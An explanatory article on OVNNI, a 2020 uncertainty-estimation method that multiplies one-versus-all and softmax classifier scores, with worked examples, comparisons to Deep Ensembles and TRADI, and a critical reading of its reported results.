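# OVNNI: estimating neural network uncertainty with one-versus-all classifiers

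## Overconfident image classifiers and the methods available by early 2020

OVNNI is a method for estimating how far to trust an image classifier's answer. Franchi, Bursuc and three colleagues, working at French universities and engineering schools and at the industrial laboratory valeo.ai, published it in June 2020 in *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification*. They paired an ordinary classifier with a set of yes/no classifiers, one per class, and multiplied their scores to give low confidence to pictures unlike the training data.

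OVNNI addresses overconfidence in deep neural networks (DNNs), which are many-layered models that learn their internal numbers, or weights, from examples. By the late 2010s DNNs labelled photographs very accurately, but they often assigned high confidence to wrong labels, including labels for pictures that belonged to none of the classes they were trained on. This matters most where another system acts on the label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently detect an obstacle. The car can do this only if the network's confidence drops when its output is likely to be wrong.

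### From scores to probabilities

For each picture, a classifier with K classes computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the maximum class probability (MCP), is the simplest confidence score.

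Suppose a network classifies cats, dogs and horses, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates these to get about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum to give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Now suppose a photograph of a house number produces the logits −3, −6 and −7. All three are low, as they should be, since the picture resembles none of the animals. But each is exactly 7 below the corresponding logit for the cat, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so "cat" again gets a probability of 0.936. Real logits need not all shift by the same amount, but when they do, softmax removes the evidence that the image fits none of the classes.

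*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers* (Padhy, Nado and colleagues, 2020) says that softmax makes a closed-world assumption, because it divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for "something else". The paper also faults softmax classifiers for computing logits as a linear function of the network's last-layer features, since earlier research had found that confidence computed this way does not decrease with distance from the training data.

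The exponential in the softmax worsens overconfidence because it turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise and letters from the notMNIST dataset to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Its average confidence was 91% on the noise and 92% on the letters.

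### Kinds of uncertainty and how researchers measure them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more training data. *TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019) offers an example that fits each. A person in a cat costume sits on the border between two classes, and a network that never saw a plastic bag in training confidently labels one as rock. The bag is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because the training data contained nothing of its kind, while in-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data. OOD detection means telling the two apart, usually by putting a threshold on a confidence score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term.

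Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets 80 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average departure from this ideal. It sorts n predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, usually 15, and compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the mean confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

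Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, but only 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 4% and 10% for most networks of 2017. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s. They attributed much of this calibration error to training, because a large network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number fitted on held-out data. It reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to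 1.3% without changing any predicted label. The method relies on the held-out and test pictures coming from the same source, so it isn't guaranteed to work on OOD inputs.

The ECE values in the TRADI paper are not comparable with these, because Franchi and colleagues computed them over known and unknown test inputs together. Their digit experiment pooled 10,000 digits with 19,000 letters. A digit classifier cannot label a letter correctly, so about two thirds of the predictions were bound to be wrong, and a low ECE required low confidence on the letters. ECE computed this way partly measures OOD detection.

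Three other measures show how well a score separates two groups, such as known and unknown inputs. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one; guessing gives 50%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the selected inputs belong to the target group, the one being detected, as the threshold loosens to include more of that group. Guessing gives an AUPR roughly equal to the target group's share of the data, so 10% can be respectable when unknown inputs are the target and are rare. FPR-95%-TPR is the share of the other group caught when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the target group, so lower is better. Researchers also use AUC and AUPR to measure how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones; "AUPR success" takes the right ones as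 the target, and "AUPR error" the wrong ones.

Some of the networks below perform semantic segmentation, which means they assign a class to every pixel of an image. The usual accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes.

### Rival methods from 2015 to 2019

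MCP requires no extra computation, and it works better than its inflated values suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that misclassified and unknown inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified ones, even when all the scores are high. The AUC was 85% for distinguishing digits from notMNIST letters, and 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images (small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) from photographs of scenes. MCP became the standard baseline and was still described as "nontrivial to surpass" in the 2021 survey.

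Other researchers tried to represent uncertainty about the network's weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each, which becomes impractical with millions of weights. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed Monte Carlo Dropout, a substitute that needs less computation. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, but leaves it on at test time, runs each picture through the network several times and averages the results. The method needs only one trained network, but Franchi and colleagues objected in the TRADI paper that its uncertainty does not shrink during training and that its benefits are limited for the convolutional layers common in image networks.

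Deep Ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed in 2016, trains several copies of one classifier from different random starts and averages their predictions. The copies end up with different weights, so their predictions can differ on inputs where the training data doesn't constrain them. Franchi and colleagues treated the method as the state of the art in 2020. Its drawback is that ten copies take about ten times as long to train as one.

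ODIN (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses a single trained classifier. It applies a temperature to the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it, to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown inputs. ConfidNet (Corbière et al., 2019) trains an additional network to predict how far the classifier's answer can be trusted.

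Designers of other detectors added sample outliers, pictures from outside the known classes, to the training data. Liang and colleagues thought this impractical because there are "infinitely many" possible outliers. Franchi and colleagues objected that such a detector is likely to specialise in the anomalies in its training data. The worry is reasonable, but they did not test it and left outlier-trained methods out of their comparisons.

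### TRADI

In December 2019, six months before OVNNI, the same five authors proposed TRADI, which aimed to get the benefit of an ensemble from one training run. Training changes a network's weights over many small steps, and usually only the final values are kept. TRADI models each weight as normally distributed and tracks its mean and variance throughout training with Kalman filters, a standard technique for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each step, one filter predicts the new mean from the old one and the latest gradient, then corrects the prediction with the weight's observed value. A second filter does the same for the variance.

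Weights also vary together, but the number of pairwise covariances grows with the square of the number of weights. Franchi and colleagues therefore assumed that different layers are independent and approximated the remaining covariances from the tracked variances and the similarity of the weights' values. At test time, TRADI samples typically 20 complete networks from this distribution and averages their predictions.

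On StreetHazards, a segmentation dataset of synthetic street scenes with unfamiliar objects, Deep Ensembles took 132 hours 19 minutes to train. TRADI took 15 hours 36 minutes, only 2 hours 22 minutes longer than a single network. TRADI's OOD detection was close to that of Deep Ensembles, with an AUC of 89.2% against 90.0%, though plain MCP already reached 88.7%. TRADI saves time only in training, since every test image still has to pass through all the sampled networks.

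TRADI, Monte Carlo Dropout and Deep Ensembles all average softmax outputs, so the averaged probabilities still sum to one. If all the networks make the same confident mistake about an unknown image, averaging their outputs does not reveal it.

### One-versus-all classification before deep learning

An older technique avoids the constraint that probabilities must sum to one. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two groups of points by the boundary with the widest margin, so it handles only two classes at a time. To choose among K classes, practitioners trained K machines, each to separate one class from all the others together. This is one-versus-all (OVA) classification. The main alternative, one-versus-one, trains a machine for every pair of classes, which means 325 machines for the 26 letters of the alphabet. (Some authors call that scheme "all-versus-all", a name that the OVNNI paper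 uses for an ordinary classifier.)

If each one-versus-all classifier returns only yes or no, some inputs get no yes and others get several. Gidudu, Hulley and Marwala (2007), in *Image Classification Using SVMs*, counted such cases in a satellite image of Jinja, Uganda, whose pixels they classified as built-up land, vegetation or water. With linear SVMs, one-versus-all left 700 pixels without a class and put 9,048 in more than one, while one-versus-one left 16 without a class and put none in more than one. The difference in overall accuracy between the two methods was not significant.

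The usual fix is winner-takes-all, which picks the class whose SVM gives the highest continuous score, even if every score is negative. This always produces an answer, but it discards the fact that no SVM returned a yes, which a detector of unknown inputs needs. However, a no from every SVM does not always mean that the input is unfamiliar. Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, discusses a known weakness of SVMs in regions where no class has a probability above one half. If the true probabilities are 40, 30 and 30%, every SVM is right to return a no because the input is ambiguous.

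Researchers disagreed about whether one-versus-all was less accurate than other schemes. Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, disputed much of the recent literature and argued that it is as accurate as any other scheme if the binary classifiers are well tuned. In a 2006 lecture, Rifkin discussed a satellite dataset on which earlier researchers had reported an error of 40.9% for one-versus-all and 27.8% for one-versus-one. With better settings he got 7.9% for both, though he admitted to tuning on the test data. Cross-validated experiments with Klautau gave similar figures. However, one-versus-all did worse by 7 and 11 percentage points on two datasets with 29 and 48 classes, some of them nearly empty. *Which Is the Best Multiclass SVM Method?* (2005) also found winner-takes-all, a one-versus-all method, inferior to a one-versus-one scheme that combines pairwise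 probabilities.

Winner-takes-all also assumes that all K machines are equally trustworthy. Yi Liu and Yuan Zheng proposed in 2005 to weight each machine's output by its reliability. de Lannoy, François and Verleysen (2011), in *Class-Specific Feature Selection for One-Against-All Multiclass SVMs*, give the weight as

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)}{Cn}\right)$$

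The numerator is the quantity an SVM minimises in training. It grows when the margin is narrow (a large $\lVert w\rVert$) or when training points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets the balance between the two. An SVM that separates its class cleanly gets a weight near one. In this form each SVM has a single weight for all inputs, whereas Franchi and colleagues describe a local version that estimates reliability from the training samples nearest to the input. OVNNI later replaced this weight with an ordinary network's score. In tests by de Lannoy and colleagues, the single weight lowered the error from 10.0% to 9.8% on one dataset but raised it from 4.5% to 9.5% on another.

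Deep learning removed the main reason for one-versus-all. With softmax, one network learns to choose among all K classes in a single training run, while one-versus-all with separate networks needs K runs. One StreetHazards network took 13 hours to train, so at that rate a dozen classes would take nearly a week. The training data are also unbalanced, a drawback that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still lists. With ten classes of equal size, each network trains on nine negative examples for every positive one. Even the scheme's defenders had claimed only that it matched the accuracy of its rivals, which was little reason to accept these drawbacks. Padhy and colleagues note that Lei Shu and colleagues still used it in 2017 for open-set recognition, where a classifier must reject inputs from classes it does not know, because a set of yes/no outputs can express "none of the above".

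## The 2020 proposal: multiplying one-versus-all and ordinary classifier scores

Franchi and colleagues treated an input that every binary classifier rejects as possibly unknown, whereas SVM practitioners had considered such inputs a nuisance. They trained one deep one-versus-all (OVA) network per class alongside an ordinary softmax classifier, which they call the all-versus-all (AVA) network.

### Training and scoring

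The method starts by relabelling the training set once per class. For class j, every picture gets one of two labels, "class j" or "anything else". A training set of cats, dogs and horses is relabelled three times, and the labelling for cats gives dogs and horses the same label.

A separate binary network then trains on each labelling. The loss is cross-entropy, which for each picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Because "anything else" usually covers far more pictures than class j, Franchi and colleagues weight each side of the task by 1 − τ, where τ is that side's share of the training data. With ten equally sized classes, class j has 10% of the pictures and a weight of 0.9, and the rest have 90% and a weight of 0.1, so both sides count equally in total.

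With plain cross-entropy, a perfectly trained OVA network would output the true probability of class j, but with the weighting it outputs the probability that would hold if class j and the other classes combined were equally common. In the ten-class case, a picture with a true probability of 0.4 should get an output of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. OVA outputs therefore tend to be too high as probabilities, even when training goes perfectly.

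The AVA network trains on the original labels in the usual way. For a new picture x, the score for class j is

$$p_j(x) = P(Y_j = 1 \mid x, \omega^j) \times P(Y = j \mid x, \omega)$$

OVNNI scores each class $j$ by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability of "class j" from the one-versus-all (OVA) network for that class, which has weights $\omega^j$. The second is the softmax probability of the same class from the ordinary all-versus-all (AVA) network, which has weights $\omega$. OVNNI predicts the class with the largest product and uses that product as its confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it does this for every pixel. OVNNI does not use outlier data at any step.

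### A worked example

The table applies the formula to four pictures, using invented numbers. Each triple gives the values for cat, dog and horse in that order. The AVA probabilities for the cat and house-number pictures come from the earlier softmax example.

| Picture | AVA probabilities | OVA probabilities | Products | Prediction and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.889, 0.001, 0.000 | Cat, 0.89 |
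| Blurred photograph of a cat or a dog | 0.52, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.63, 0.60, 0.01 | 0.328, 0.276, 0.000 | Cat, 0.33 |
| House number | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.35, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.328, 0.001, 0.000 | Cat, 0.33 |
| Fox | 0.06, 0.92, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.90, 0.01 | 0.002, 0.828, 0.000 | Dog, 0.83 |

The method works as intended on the house number. The AVA network gives "cat" as high a score as it did for the real cat, but the cat network gives only 0.35, so the product falls to 0.33. The method can fail when an image belongs to none of the three classes but both networks give the same class a high score. This happens with the fox, which the AVA network and the dog network both score highly as a dog, so its final score is nearly as high as the clear cat's.

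The blurred pet and the house number get the same score for different reasons. The first is ambiguous between two known classes (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). A sharper photograph would resolve only the first. Franchi and colleagues present OVNNI as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and write that it can distinguish inputs equally close to several classes from inputs far from all of them. In the table, two OVA networks give yes the higher probability for the blurred pet, and none does for the house number. But the final score keeps only the largest product, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

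Later research has found the same limitation in other single scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that a binary classifier's output of 0.5 can mean either that two classes overlap or that the training data near the input are too sparse. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, makes a similar objection to predictive entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, computed an aleatoric and an epistemic score for each picture. Faces that human annotators disagreed about had high aleatoric scores, while OOD pictures had high epistemic ones, and no threshold on a single score could separate the two groups. The two scores still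 overlapped, since both correlated with annotators' disagreement, at 0.657 for the aleatoric score and 0.586 for the epistemic one.

### Why the authors expected it to work

Franchi and colleagues took the idea of multiplying from the SVM reliability weights, using the AVA probability in place of an OVA network's local reliability. The two are analogous but not equivalent, since the SVM weight came from the classifier's own training loss, whereas an AVA probability comes from a different network and can be far too high on unknown inputs, as with the house number.

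Their second reason is that each OVA network learns to reject other classes. The cat network has to reject dogs and horses, which stand in for everything that isn't a cat, so it "learns in some sense the out of distribution classes" without any outlier data. But dogs and horses are a narrow sample of everything else. Franchi and colleagues raise much the same objection to detectors with an extra "background" class, which may not generalise to backgrounds absent from training. They acknowledge that OVNNI also uses some classes as background, but argue that the overlapping boundaries of many OVA networks, together with the AVA network, separate known from unknown inputs better. This claim needs to be tested by experiment, because nothing in the training forces the cat network to reject a house number.

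The third reason is diversity, since an ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. OVNNI's networks differ because they learn from different labellings, whereas the networks in Deep Ensembles differ because of their random starts. The drawback is that OVNNI has only one binary network per class. If the cat network learns something odd, there is no second cat network to average out the error, as there would be in a Deep Ensemble, where every network scores every class.

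The paper also gives accuracy as a reason for multiplying, "since AVA has lower accuracy than OVA", but its results mostly show the reverse. The AVA network labelled 93.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, against 89.3% for the OVA networks alone (the OVA ensemble). On MNIST, AVA scored 98.8% and OVA 97.2%. The one exception was pixel accuracy on CamVid, a set of street scenes, where AVA scored 85.8% and OVA 87.9%. The two names in the quoted sentence were probably swapped by mistake, since the opposite claim would fit the abstract, which credits the AVA network with a finer separation between classes.

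### The arithmetic of the product

Unlike softmax probabilities, OVNNI's products need not sum to one. Their sum is an average of the OVA probabilities, weighted by the AVA probabilities, so it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In the table it is 0.89 for the clear cat and 0.33 for the house number. A low sum can indicate that the input belongs to none of the classes. With three classes, MCP is always at least one third, while an OVNNI score can fall almost to zero.

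OVNNI's score never exceeds the smaller of the two scores it multiplies, because both are between 0 and 1. If both networks give 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each network is also well calibrated and the two always agree, their predictions at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, so OVNNI's score is nine percentage points too low. The same reduction is useful on unknown inputs, where the score should be low.

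Probability theory does supply a product rule, but it differs from OVNNI's. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived it for classifiers that examine different measurements of the same object, such as a face and a voice. For two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, the rule is

$$P(k \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{P(k \mid x_1)\,P(k \mid x_2)\,/\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(j \mid x_1)\,P(j \mid x_2)\,/\,P(j)}$$

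Here $P(k)$ is how common class $k$ is. The derivation assumes that the two measurements are independent within each class, which fails for OVNNI because both of its factors come from the same image. OVNNI also omits the division by $P(k)$ and the denominator that would make the products sum to one.

Omitting the denominator is essential. If the three animals are equally common, the full rule gives the house number a "cat" probability of 0.328 / 0.329, or more than 99%, because it again assigns all the probability to the known classes. OVNNI's formula would follow from probability theory if its first factor were the probability that the picture belongs to any known class, since the AVA network could then divide that probability among the classes. But the first factor is the probability of one particular class, so ambiguity lowers the score twice, once through each network. This is why the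 blurred pet gets 0.33 when the AVA network alone gives 0.52. The formula is a heuristic that Franchi and colleagues do not derive from a probability model.

Kittler and colleagues call the product a "severe rule" because one classifier can veto a class by giving it a probability near zero. OVNNI relies on this veto to reject unknown inputs, but an OVA network can also veto the correct class by wrongly rejecting one of its members. In a test on handwritten characters, Kittler and colleagues combined four classifiers with accuracies from 90.85% to 94.77%. The product rule reduced accuracy to 84.69%, while the sum rule, which in effect averages the probabilities, raised it to 98.05%. Their analysis showed that multiplication amplifies errors in small probabilities.

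OVNNI is less exposed to this problem because it multiplies two factors instead of four. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.3%, slightly above the AVA network's. Averaging the two probabilities would also suit its purpose poorly. In the worked example, the house number would score 0.64 and the blurred pet 0.58, ranking the unknown picture above the known one.

### Four requirements for a confidence measure

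Franchi and colleagues require a confidence measure to

1. be bounded;
2. take low values on OOD data;
3. match the accuracy of the predictions;
4. increase when the network gets more training samples.

The design guarantees only the first, because a product of two probabilities always lies between 0 and 1. The third, calibration, must be tested, because neither the weighted OVA training nor the multiplication ensures it. The fourth must also be tested, but none of the five experiments in the 2020 paper varies the amount of training data.

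Multiplying the scores makes low values on OOD data more likely than with the AVA network alone, since the OVNNI score can never be higher than MCP, but it does not guarantee them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. They proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

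The theorem holds for any number of classes, so it also covers the binary OVA networks, though these may become certain of "anything else" rather than of their own class. Far enough from the training data, the AVA network becomes nearly certain of one class, and the OVA network for that class approaches either 0 or 1. The OVNNI score for that class approaches the same value, and the design does not determine which. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit, but Hein and colleagues note that their technique can in principle still produce confident predictions on images.

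### Two visualisations with handwritten digits

To show how OVNNI treats unknown inputs, Franchi and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, then tested them on all ten digits, so that 3 to 9 were unknown. They plotted the three scores for each test image as a point in three-dimensional space. Softmax outputs and the averages from Deep Ensembles always fall on a flat triangle, called a simplex, whose corners represent complete certainty in one class. Many of OVNNI's points fell off the triangle, and the unknown digits lay far from its corners. The formula moves points off the triangle whenever the OVA outputs are below one, so the informative result is the position of the unknown digits, though Franchi and colleagues give no measurement of it for this experiment.

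The other experiment used all ten digits for training and notMNIST letters as the unknown inputs. The authors examined features, the internal values computed just before a network's final classification. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points close together. The letters were mixed with the digits in the centre of the AVA network's features, but lay nearer the edge of the OVA features with both techniques. The authors concluded that OVA training produces more useful features.

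The comparison is weaker than it looks because one plot combines OVA features from as many as ten networks. For each picture, Franchi and colleagues took the features from the predicted class's network. They trained these networks separately, so a given feature may represent different things in different networks. Some of the visible separation may therefore reflect which network each point came from.

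### Cost

For K classes, OVNNI needs K + 1 networks, so ten classes require 11 and a thousand require 1,001. As described, the method also runs every test picture through all of them. Franchi and colleagues used the same number of models for the rival ensemble and Bayesian methods, so the comparison was even in that respect. But Deep Ensembles can use five networks whatever the number of classes, while the computation OVNNI needs grows with K. Padhy and colleagues avoided this growth by giving one network K yes/no outputs.

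Some OVA networks can be skipped at test time, although the 2020 paper does not mention this. A product cannot exceed its AVA factor, so a class whose AVA score is below a product already computed cannot have the highest product. For the clear cat, the AVA and cat networks give a product of 0.889, while the dog and horse products cannot exceed 0.047 and 0.017, so the dog and horse networks need not run. For the blurred pet, the dog network would also have to run. All K + 1 networks must still be trained.

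Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2022) responded to the objection about extra computation in the journal version, *One Versus All for Deep Neural Network for Uncertainty (OVNNI) Quantification*. They write that it is "offset by the ease of use" and by better generalisation, because the method does not depend on particular OOD datasets. Ease of use is a fair argument for ten classes, since the networks train with standard tools and need little tuning, but it is much weaker for a thousand. Independence from OOD datasets is an advantage over detectors trained on outliers, but not over Deep Ensembles or Monte Carlo Dropout, which need no outliers either.

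## The experiments of 2020 to 2022 and what their numbers show

Franchi and colleagues ran OVNNI, Deep Ensembles and several other methods on two image-classification tests and three street-scene tests. Whether OVNNI's extra networks are worth training depends on what they add over a Deep Ensemble of similar size.

### From preprint to journal article

Franchi and colleagues posted the first version of the OVNNI paper online on 1 June 2020. That December they presented a poster at an online meetup on Bayesian deep learning, which replaced the usual workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers, NeurIPS Europe (2020), said they would do a light editorial review and reject only irrelevant posters, so acceptance did not mean the results had been checked. One attendee summarised all 71 posters, including OVNNI, in *neurips bdl speedrun* (2020).

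The journal version, which was peer reviewed, ran to 13 pages in *IEEE Access* in January 2022. Franchi and colleagues changed the French word "Incertitude" in the title to "Uncertainty", and the abstract's description of ordinary networks from "usually uncalibrated" to "usually overconfident". They kept the claim of state-of-the-art performance "in quantifying OOD data across multiple datasets and architectures". The OVNNI figures below come from the December 2020 poster.

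### The five tests

In the digit test, networks with three hidden layers are trained on the MNIST digits, and the unknown inputs are letters from notMNIST. In the second test, ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, is trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown inputs are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

The other three tests involve semantic segmentation, so the known and unknown inputs are pixels. For CamVid, Franchi and colleagues used ENet, a compact network, and removed pedestrians, bicycles and cars from the training labels. For StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, they used PSPNet, a larger network that combines information from several image scales.

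StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator. According to *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), it has 5,125 training images, 1,031 validation images without anomalies, and 1,500 test images into which its makers inserted 3D models of unfamiliar objects. BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs, with 6,688 for training and 361 for testing on the unknown objects, motorcycles and trains. A later version, used in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), also treats bicycles as unknown and divides the images differently, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

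The table shows how well four methods separate unknown from known inputs. Each cell gives AUC / AUPR / FPR-95%-TPR in per cent; higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for the third.

| Test | MCP | Deep Ensembles | OVA ensemble | OVNNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, notMNIST | 94.0 / 96.0 / 24.6 | 97.2 / 98.0 / 9.2 | 98.9 / 99.4 / 5.9 | 99.3 / 99.6 / 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 80.4 / 89.7 / 61.5 | 93.0 / 96.2 / 19.3 | 88.5 / 93.0 / 30.9 | 92.2 / 95.8 / 23.3 |
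| CamVid | 75.4 / 10.0 / 65.1 | 79.7 / 13.0 / 55.3 | 97.1 / 71.1 / 13.5 | 96.1 / 61.2 / 16.5 |
| StreetHazards | 88.7 / 6.9 / 26.9 | 90.0 / 7.2 / 25.4 | 91.6 / 12.7 / 21.9 | 91.2 / 12.6 / 22.2 |
| BDD-Anomaly | 86.0 / 5.4 / 27.7 | 87.0 / 6.0 / 25.0 | 87.0 / 4.9 / 29.0 | 87.2 / 6.7 / 25.0 |

OVNNI does better than MCP on every measure in every test, but its results against Deep Ensembles are mixed. It does clearly better on the digits, where it wrongly flags 3.5% of the digits when set to catch 95% of the letters, compared with 9.2% for Deep Ensembles. Deep Ensembles does better on all three measures on CIFAR-10, and the two methods are nearly level on BDD-Anomaly.

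On StreetHazards, OVNNI raises the AUPR from 7.2% to 12.6%, a large relative gain, but a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels also flags 22% of the ordinary ones.

The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for multiplying the two scores. The AVA network alone (the MCP column) has an AUC of 80.4%, the OVA ensemble has 88.5%, and their product has 92.2%. The two kinds of network must often be overconfident about different images of house numbers, as the authors had hoped.

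On CamVid and StreetHazards, however, the OVA ensemble detects unknown pixels better without the AVA network. The difference is slight on StreetHazards, but on CamVid, multiplying the OVA scores by the AVA scores lowers the AUPR from 71.1% to 61.2%. This is probably because the AVA network has low confidence at the borders between known objects, so multiplication lowers the scores of ordinary border pixels and makes them harder to tell from unknown ones.

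### The CamVid result and its unlabelled pixels

OVNNI's by far largest gain over Deep Ensembles was on CamVid, where AUC rose from 79.7% to 96.1%. This test also has the most doubtful set-up, because Franchi and colleagues removed the car, bicycle and pedestrian classes by marking their pixels as unlabelled, which left the objects visible in the training images.

Franchi and colleagues do not say how they handled unlabelled pixels when training the OVA networks. An unlabelled pixel has no correct class for an ordinary classifier to learn, so training normally skips it. Training for a binary "road or anything else" network could also skip a car pixel, or it could count the pixel as "anything else", since a car isn't a road. If such pixels were counted, every OVA network would have been trained to reject cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The test would then no longer involve unknown objects,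 and OVNNI would have had outlier data that the methods it was compared with lacked.

The results give some reason for suspicion. The OVA ensemble's AUPR is more than five times that of Deep Ensembles on CamVid, but less than twice as high on StreetHazards, where the unfamiliar objects appear only in the test images. On BDD-Anomaly it is lower. The comparison is inconclusive, because the CamVid experiment also used a different network and different unknown classes.

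OVNNI's segmentation accuracy on CamVid is also surprising. The AVA network and the OVA ensemble have mIoUs of 52.9% and 52.8%, but OVNNI, which multiplies their outputs, reaches 66.1%. Combining networks that make different mistakes can raise accuracy, but Deep Ensembles, which also combine networks, reached only 58.2%. On StreetHazards, OVNNI and the AVA network alone have the same mIoU, 54.6%.

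### Two calibration errors for CIFAR-10

Franchi and colleagues conclude on the poster that OVNNI has the best calibration in the classification tests. For CIFAR-10 they give two columns of calibration error, and a different method has the lowest error in each. Under "ECE", OVNNI has 0.187 and Deep Ensembles 0.422. Under "Real ECE", OVNNI has 0.0185 and Deep Ensembles 0.0124.

The "ECE" figures are too large to describe CIFAR-10 images alone. The single classifier labels 93.1% of those images correctly, so its ECE would be only 0.069 even if its confidence were always 1, yet the column lists 0.606. Only extreme underconfidence could produce an ECE that high on CIFAR-10 images, and the same classifier's "Real ECE" of 0.0278 rules that out if that figure covers only CIFAR-10.

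An ECE of 0.606 fits a mixed test set much better. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032, and every prediction on an SVHN house number counts as an error. The classifier therefore gets 9,310 of the 36,032 images right, an accuracy of 25.8%. If it is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is 0.258 + 0.606, or about 0.86, which is typical of an overconfident network.

This reading is inferred from the numbers, but another figure on the poster supports it. The single classifier's "AUPR success", which measures how well its confidence picks out correct answers, is 67.5%. On CIFAR-10 images alone, guessing at random which answers are correct would score about 93%, the share of correct answers. On the mixed set, it would score about 26%, so 67.5% makes sense there. Franchi and colleagues had also computed ECE over known and unknown inputs together in the TRADI paper.

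The mixed ECE therefore mostly reflects confidence on house numbers. Suppose that each method's mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images roughly equals its accuracy, as the small "Real ECE" values suggest. Nearly all the excess confidence then comes from the house numbers, and the average confidence there is

$$\text{mean confidence on SVHN} \approx \mathrm{ECE} \times \frac{36{,}032}{26{,}032}$$

This gives about 0.84 for MCP, 0.58 for Deep Ensembles and 0.26 for OVNNI. OVNNI's much lower scores on unknown pictures help anyone who acts on every answer above a fixed threshold such as 0.8. Deep Ensembles can still have the higher AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A user who can choose the threshold from suitable data would do slightly better with Deep Ensembles.

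A poor method can also get a low mixed ECE, largely by giving low confidence to everything. One such baseline in the poster combines MCP with a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the training data and rejects what falls outside it. On CIFAR-10 the baseline's mixed ECE is 0.203, nearly as good as OVNNI's, but its AUC for detecting house numbers is only 78.8%, below plain MCP's. Its "Real ECE" is 0.588 and it labels 93.1% of the known images correctly, so its average confidence on them must be about 0.34.

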